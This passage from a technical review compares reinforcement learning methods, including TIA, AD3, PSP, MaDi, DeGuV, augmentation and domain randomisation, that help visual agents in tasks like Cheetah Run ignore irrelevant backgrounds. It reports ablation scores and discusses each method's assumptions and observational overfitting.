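Model-free agents aren't always more robust to visual distractions than model-based ones. With ordinary videos playing behind the cheetah, the model-based agents TIA, Denoised MDP and PSP all had higher average scores than the model-free agent DrQv2.

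### Separate models for relevant and irrelevant parts

TIA, which stands for task informed abstractions, gives the background a model of its own. One world model learns to predict the reward. A second model learns an internal state from which another network can't predict the reward. Each model draws an image, $\hat{o}^+_t$ for the first and $\hat{o}^-_t$ for the second, and a learned mask $M_t$ combines them:

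$$\hat{o}_t = M_t \odot \hat{o}^+_t + (1-M_t) \odot \hat{o}^-_t$$

Both models are trained so that their combined image matches the real one. The second is also trained to reproduce the whole image by itself, which prevents the first from ending up doing all the reconstruction. The policy uses only the first model's state, so it never receives the information stored in the second.

This works if the irrelevant part of the image contains no information about the reward and the relevant and irrelevant parts don't influence each other. A background that depends on the agent's last action may break the first condition, because that action also affects the cheetah's speed, which determines the reward. That could explain TIA's low score with the predictable background.

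Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *AD3*, identify another case where TIA struggles, in which a second robot of the same type replays recorded movements in the background. In Cheetah Run with video backgrounds, TIA scored 432 and Dreamer 151. With a second cheetah in the background, TIA scored 474 and Dreamer 540, but TIA's results varied too much between runs to establish which was better.

Wang and colleagues explain that training the second model to reproduce the whole image makes sense when the background fills most of the image. When the two cheetahs take up about the same amount of space, the models can swap roles, and the policy then receives the state of the wrong cheetah.

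The researchers' method, AD3, infers a hidden "action" for the distractor from changes in the image that the agent's action can't explain. The model of the irrelevant part uses these inferred actions to predict what the distractor will do next. AD3 scored 658 with videos and 653 with the second cheetah. When the researchers gave the model of the irrelevant part the agent's actions instead, it and the model of the relevant part swapped roles.

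AD3 assumes that the distractor moves independently of the agent. A shadow or the coloured grids in the December 2024 test would violate that assumption.

### Weighting the reconstruction by its effect on the policy

PSP (policy-shaped prediction) keeps a single world model but changes how much each pixel counts in the reconstruction loss. It computes the gradient of the policy's action with respect to each pixel, as in a gradient-based saliency map. A separate pretrained network divides the image into objects, and every pixel $i$ gets the average for its object $G(i)$:

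$$W_i = \frac{1}{|G(i)|}\sum_{j \in G(i)} \left|\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

Here $a$ is the sum of the components of the action and $x_j$ is the value of pixel $j$. Averaging over objects reduces the noise in the gradients. PSP then mixes these weights with uniform weights over all pixels, in a ratio of nine to one. Without the uniform weights, a policy that ignores the legs early in training would produce a world model that ignores them too, and the policy could never learn to use them.

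PSP has another component. A small network tries to identify the agent's previous action from the encoder's output, and the encoder trains to make this impossible. Hutson and colleagues switched these components on and off in Cheetah Run:

| Added to DreamerV3 | Plain background | Predictable background |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 521 | 158 |
| Hiding the previous action | 674 | 324 |
| Policy weights, pixel by pixel | 418 | 379 |
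| Value weights, pixel by pixel | 382 | 446 |
| Policy weights, averaged by object | 654 | 231 |
| Full PSP | 712 | 383 |

Hiding the previous action doubled the score by itself with the predictable background. Much of PSP's improvement may therefore not come from the weighting. Hiding the previous action also suits this test unusually well, because the background depends on that action.

Hutson and colleagues expected the policy's gradients to be more useful than the critic's, because choosing an action requires details that may not matter for predicting value, such as the distance from a foot to the ground. The results don't support this. Weights from the critic gave a higher score with the predictable background and a slightly lower one with the plain background, but the runs varied too much for either difference to be reliable.

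PSP assumes that each pixel belongs to one object and that some objects matter more than others. It also assumes that the current policy's gradients are a good guide to what matters, an assumption that Atrey and colleagues criticised in their work on saliency maps.

### Learned masks

Grooten and colleagues' method, MaDi, removes distractions before the image reaches the encoder. A small network gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, and MaDi multiplies the pixel by that number. The network adds about 0.2% to the agent's parameters and needs no labels showing which pixels are relevant.

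The mask learns from the critic's loss. Hiding the cheetah makes the state's value harder to predict, so the loss trains the mask to leave the cheetah visible. An unchanging background causes no errors, so the loss does not train the mask to hide it. Grooten and colleagues therefore alter the training images strongly, so that the same stored step appears with different backgrounds while its value stays the same. Hiding the background then gives the critic a more consistent input and lowers its loss.

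MaDi therefore assumes that the irrelevant parts of the training images vary. It also treats anything that helps predict value as relevant, so it isn't trained to hide a cue like the background colour in Ninja unless the altered images break the link between that cue and value. The masking network processes one frame at a time, so it should have difficulty hiding a second cheetah that differs from the first only in how it moves.

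In DeGuV, Pham and colleagues compute the mask from a depth image, which records the distance to each point in the scene. Changing the colours in the ordinary image doesn't affect the depth image, so the masking network has a more stable input. This relies on relevant things being recognisable from their shape and distance. The mask wouldn't help an agent choose between two buttons that differ only in colour, although the agent could still see the colours of any buttons the mask left visible. Blüml and colleagues' object masks for Atari don't require learning what is relevant, but they get the objects' positions from the game's memory, and a robot has no such memory.

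### Varying the training images

Random cropping raised SAC's score on plain images from 265 to 836. Cropping shifts the robot within the image without changing the correct action, so the encoder has to recognise the robot in slightly different positions. Stronger augmentations pass the image through a random filter or overlay an unrelated photograph.

All of these methods assume that the change leaves the correct action the same. Altering the colours is safe when the task is to make a cheetah run, but it could ruin Selder and colleagues' pointing task, where agents could tell the target from the distractor only by brightness. More varied images are also harder to learn from, and Pham and colleagues note that augmentation can slow learning and make it less stable.

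The backgrounds used in training also have to resemble those the agent will meet later. Fu and colleagues tested their Cheetah agents on videos of people walking dogs. Dreamer agents trained with driving videos scored 313, about the same as on the driving videos. Those trained with white noise fell from 755 to 227, and those trained on plain images fell from 876 to 21. Across three tasks, TIA agents trained with noise did no better overall than Dreamer agents trained with noise, so separating the background during training doesn't teach an agent to ignore every new background.

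Robotics researchers often vary the simulator itself, which they call domain randomisation. Dai and colleagues compared PPO agents trained on randomised colours and textures with agents trained on fixed ones. When the colours never change, an agent can find the red target ball by responding to a large enough patch of red, without recognising the ball's shape. The convolutional filters of the agents trained with randomisation responded to more complex spatial patterns, and these agents coped better with visual changes they hadn't seen before.

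Agents trained on randomised visuals also needed more experience. Under some training conditions, they failed with the simulator's ordinary colours and textures, even though these look much simpler than the randomised versions. Dai and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the randomised visuals.

### Scenery that moves with the agent

Unlike an unrelated video, the scenery in a game often indicates how well an agent is doing. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang et al., 2020) studies agents that learn to rely on such scenery. In the platform game Sonic the Hedgehog, for example, the background scrolls as the player runs through a level. An agent can learn to jump when it sees a particular cloud, because that cloud always appears just before an obstacle in that level.

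Song and colleagues describe the image as a combination of two functions of the game's true state $s$:

$$o = h\big(f(s),\,g_\theta(s)\big)$$

The function $f$ gives the features that mean the same thing in every level, such as the obstacle. The function $g_\theta$ gives the features that depend on the level $\theta$, such as the clouds. Both kinds of feature depend on the state, so in a familiar level the clouds are a redundant cue, like the second ball in Pong. In a new level the clouds are in different places, and an agent that relies on them can fail.

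This redundancy makes the clouds harder to remove than an unrelated video. TIA's second model would have to exclude them if they helped predict the reward, and a mask trained on value errors could leave them visible for the same reason. Cropping shifts the cloud and the obstacle together, so they stay correlated. Training on many levels, or replacing the background with unrelated images, removes that correlation and makes the obstacle the more reliable cue.
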